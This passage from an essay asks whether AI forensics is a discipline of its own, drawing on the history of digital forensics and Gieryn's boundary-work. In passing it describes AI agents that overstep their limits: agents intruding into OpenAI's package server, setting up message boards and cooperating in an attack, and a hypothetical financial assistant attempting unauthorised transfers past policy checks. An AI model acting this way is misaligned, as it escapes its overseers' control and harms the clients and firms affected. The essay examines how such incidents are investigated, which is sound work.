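Baggili and Behzadan complained that these communities weren't working together, but the survey they cited is weak support. They report that 67 percent of digital forensic practitioners "disagreed, agreed or were neutral" about their own competence in data science, a range that covers almost every possible answer.

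Placing AI forensics under AI safety could also make investigators look biased. Safety researchers want to prevent AI systems from causing harm, but an investigator must be willing to find that the system worked properly and a customer committed the fraud. That finding might be as awkward for someone from an organisation that campaigns about the dangers of AI as a finding that the system failed would be for its provider. Dehghantanha and Homayoun instead treat AI safety as a neighbouring field that helps investigators list possible causes.

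AI forensics could also be incident response applied to new software. Security teams already contain intrusions, preserve evidence and work out what happened, and the guide by Kent and colleagues treats forensic techniques as part of that job. OpenAI's response on 5 July fits this description well, because its staff preserved the package server's storage while shutting the agents out. A separate forensic team that arrived a week later might have found much less.

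But a response team can finish its work while important questions remain open. OpenAI's staff restored the service without preventing agents from setting up another message board. Other cases involve no emergency. If an applicant learns in September that a recruitment system may have discriminated against her in January, someone still has to establish why the system rejected her.

AI forensics is best described as a young branch of digital forensics. People practise it in incident response, among other settings, and it uses methods from AI research that ordinary examiners lack. The study of a model's motives fits this description least well. A disk examiner may look for evidence of a suspect's intentions, whereas an AI examiner has to ask whether the system under examination had intentions at all.

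### When nothing has gone wrong

Some businesses use "forensics" for work that involves no incident. Alvarez & Marsal's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Model Forensics* (2024) describes a service for companies considering a merger, an investment or a new supplier. The consultancy's staff review the data and code, reproduce the model, and compare its results with at least three references, such as the owner's reported figures or industry benchmarks. They score the model on 11 criteria, including security, fairness, code quality and how easily competitors could copy it.

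One of its clients was a committee of creditors in a financial technology company's multi-billion-dollar bankruptcy. The creditors had to make recommendations about the company's assets, so they wanted to know whether its models were valid and novel, not whether a model had caused the bankruptcy.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun cite Alvarez & Marsal as evidence that demand for forensic analysis extends well beyond the EU's AI Act. They also mention mergers and supplier checks to show how broad the field is. Including these conflicts with their definition, which limits AI forensics to work that follows an incident.

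One solution would be to drop the post-incident condition and call any examination forensic if its results could stand up in court. The word has always been connected with courts, and a buyer may well sue if a model proves worthless. But this definition would also cover a carefully documented audit, so a client who paid for "forensics" wouldn't know whether to expect an explanation of an event or a list of scores.

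The term "AI forensics" should therefore not cover Alvarez & Marsal's service. "Due diligence" already describes it accurately, and the firm's paper doesn't mention chain of custody. Due diligence can still turn into forensics, for example if a buyer finds that the seller's test results came from another company's model and wants to know who replaced the model, when, and whether the seller's directors knew.

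Near misses are a better reason to adjust the definition. Suppose the financial firm's assistant attempts 60 unauthorised transfers and the policy checks block 57 of them. An investigator who studied only the three completed transfers would see the checks fail every time. If she also studied the 57 near misses, she would find that the checks failed in 5 percent of attempts, and she would have more evidence about why the assistant kept trying.

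A blocked attempt counts as an incident if the definition covers unauthorised actions as well as harm. Aviation authorities similarly investigate serious incidents in which aircraft nearly collide. Nobody outside OpenAI had yet suffered any harm at the time of the company's alarm on 27 June, but a fuller investigation of it might have prevented the intrusion at Hugging Face.

If an engineer only notices that the assistant could make transfers while the checks were offline, and it has never tried to, there is no event to reconstruct. The 2001 definition of digital forensics that Baggili and Behzadan quote might still include her work, because it covers "helping to anticipate unauthorized actions". But if every search for a weakness counted as forensics, red-teaming would too.

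A more useful condition than "post-incident" would be that the investigation concerns a particular past event, known or suspected, whether or not it caused harm. This would include investigating a blocked transfer or an allegation that someone copied a competitor's model, but not valuing a model for a merger.

### Which marks of a discipline it has

Digital forensics was a practical trade long before it had much scientific support. In the 1980s, investigators often searched a suspect's computer with ordinary system administration tools, which could alter the data and led to claims of tampering. Many of these investigators weren't trained examiners. In 1986 Cliff Stoll, an astronomer reassigned to manage computers, began tracking a hacker after noticing a 75-cent discrepancy in his laboratory's accounts. Programs for making exact copies of disks became available around 1990.

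According to the digital forensics researcher Nicole Beebe, older forensic sciences such as toxicology grew out of academic research, while digital forensics grew out of the work of practitioners with problems to solve. In 2001, more than 50 researchers, investigators and analysts met in Utica, New York, to build a research community that would apply the scientific method. The US Air Force's research laboratory was a sponsor, and soldiers, civilians and police were expected to use the results (DFRWS, 2001). The roadmap that followed defined the field and described how an investigation should proceed.

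Professional certificates appeared at about the same time. In a practical paper for one of them, Leibolt analysed a laptop from a real case in which the president of an employees' club suspected the treasurer of taking its money. Research developed more slowly. Nance, Hay and Bishop (2009) observed in *Digital Forensics* that most tools and practices were still responses to specific threats rather than products of a research plan. An international standard for collecting and preserving digital evidence followed in 2012.

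In 2022, Lyle and colleagues concluded that digital forensics had a firm foundation in computer science. They counted at least 11,000 digital forensic laboratories in the United States and reported that most of the at least 250 tools tested had only minor faults. Yet examiners checked many methods informally, through blogs and online videos. A study of how well examiners answered test questions had too few participants to draw statistically significant conclusions.

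Baggili and Behzadan defined AI forensics and listed its branches before it had much casework. It now has catalogues of evidence and proposed procedures, some still untested on real cases, but Dehghantanha and Homayoun say it lacks standards, tools and trained investigators as mature as those for examining disks and memory.

The US cybersecurity agency CISA lists an online, self-paced course that teaches both forensics and incident response for AI systems. The course's stated aims focus on attacks, but investigators also need to recognise harm that a model caused without an attacker.

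It is harder to judge whether AI forensics has institutions of its own. METR has conducted serious investigations, but companies had to invite it in, whereas a police laboratory doesn't depend on suspects for access.

AI forensics most needs to differ from digital forensics in its treatment of error rates. Lyle and colleagues say that digital processes tend to make systematic errors rather than random ones. For example, a program that misreads timestamps from one particular time zone will be wrong about every file from that zone and right about the others, so its average error rate depends mainly on which files an examiner tests. Even if that rate were 2 percent, the program would still misread every file from that zone, including any that a suspect's alibi depended on.

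The Scientific Working Group on Digital Evidence warns in *Establishing Confidence in Digital and Multimedia Evidence Forensic Results* that statistical error rates can be inappropriate or misleading. Examiners can instead identify how a method might fail and take steps to prevent or detect each failure. *E3016-18 Confidence in Digital Forensic Results* (2021), a set of NIST slides on a published standard for this approach, adds that people confuse the statistical meaning of "error" with its everyday meaning of a blunder.

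That approach works for a program that extracts an agent's logs, but not for every method in AI forensics. A judgement about a model's motive may change from one replay to the next, or when investigators reword a question. Such errors are at least partly random, so investigators need to know how often the method is wrong in cases where the truth is known. The tests with planted behaviours are a start, but they mostly measure whether someone can discover a model's tendencies.

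AI forensics is in most respects about where digital forensics was in 2001. It has a definition, a research agenda and a few striking cases, but far fewer people who do the work every day than digital forensics had then.

### Who benefits from the boundary

A new field can bring its founders grants, students and paid work as expert witnesses. In *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science* (1983), the sociologist Thomas Gieryn studied how scientists draw lines around their work to gain authority and resources. He used the term "boundary-work" for the way they publicly emphasise whichever features set science apart from a rival. He expected people to draw lines between disciplines and specialties in the same way.

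One of his examples is John Tyndall, a Victorian physicist who wanted more public support for science. Tyndall stressed that science was useful and based on observable facts when he compared it with religion, but that it was theoretical and worth pursuing for its own sake when he compared it with engineering.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun also contrast forensics with each neighbouring field in a different way. They emphasise that forensics is retrospective when they compare it with auditing, and that it treats records as evidence when they compare it with observability. However, one investigation can easily have both features, so their descriptions are more compatible than Tyndall's.

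In a closer example from Gieryn, a 1982 panel of the US National Academy of Sciences separated basic research from technology when it argued against government limits on scientific communication. When it argued that science deserved support, it emphasised how much technology owed to basic research. Similarly, Dehghantanha and Homayoun use a narrow boundary to distinguish AI forensics from auditing, and a wider one, which includes mergers, to show that there is demand for it.

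Gieryn expected boundary-work when a profession tries to expand into others' territory, exclude rivals or protect its independence. Expansion fits AI forensics reasonably well, especially when a consultancy uses a word associated with courts to sell an evaluation. The two papers that define the field show less sign of exclusion. Baggili and Behzadan wanted two communities to cooperate, and Dehghantanha and Homayoun invite others to test and challenge their proposal. By contrast, the Edinburgh anatomists whom Gieryn also studied shut out the phrenologists, who claimed to read character from bumps on the skull.

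The boundary may still be right, and its supporters may be honest. Gieryn didn't accuse Tyndall of bad faith, because science really is both practical and theoretical. Rules on who may practise medicine benefit patients as well as doctors. The boundary around AI forensics is worth having if it also helps victims, courts or companies under investigation.

Researchers may not have the final say on whether AI forensics is a field of its own. In *Cultural Boundaries of Science*, Gieryn argues that the authority of science depends on what happens to its claims in places such as courtrooms and boardrooms. A few court rulings on whether to admit investigators' testimony could influence AI forensics more than any definition.

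### Whether to keep the labels apart

With separate labels, people can tell which question somebody has answered. After an unauthorised transfer, the financial firm might announce that outside experts had "reviewed" its assistant and found that it met industry standards. The client could think the experts had investigated her loss, when they had only audited the assistant's current version. If the firm had to call the work an audit, she would know to ask whether anyone had investigated the transfer.

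Calling an investigation "forensic" also affects how people treat evidence. If a manager tells an engineer that a forensic investigation has begun, the engineer has a clear reason to save a copy of a suspect document before removing it. The label can also prompt the firm to ask whether the person who designed its monitor should investigate why the monitor failed.

But strict rules about who may do forensic work could keep useful people out. Most trained disk examiners couldn't explain why hundreds of agents had cooperated in an attack, and few AI researchers know how to record who has handled evidence. If OpenAI had accepted only certified forensic examiners, it might have turned away the METR and Redwood researchers who questioned its account of the agents' motives. Texas already requires a private investigator's licence for some analysis of non-public computer data, so an outside researcher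 a company hired to read an agent's private transcripts might need one.

Labels such as "forensics" and "interpretability" make more sense for tasks than for people. The firm's engineer can export the logs, because she knows where they are, while someone independent records what she exported and computes the digests. An interpretability researcher can then experiment on a copy of the model. She doesn't have to be an expert on the law of evidence, but someone has to record which copy she used and keep the original unchanged.
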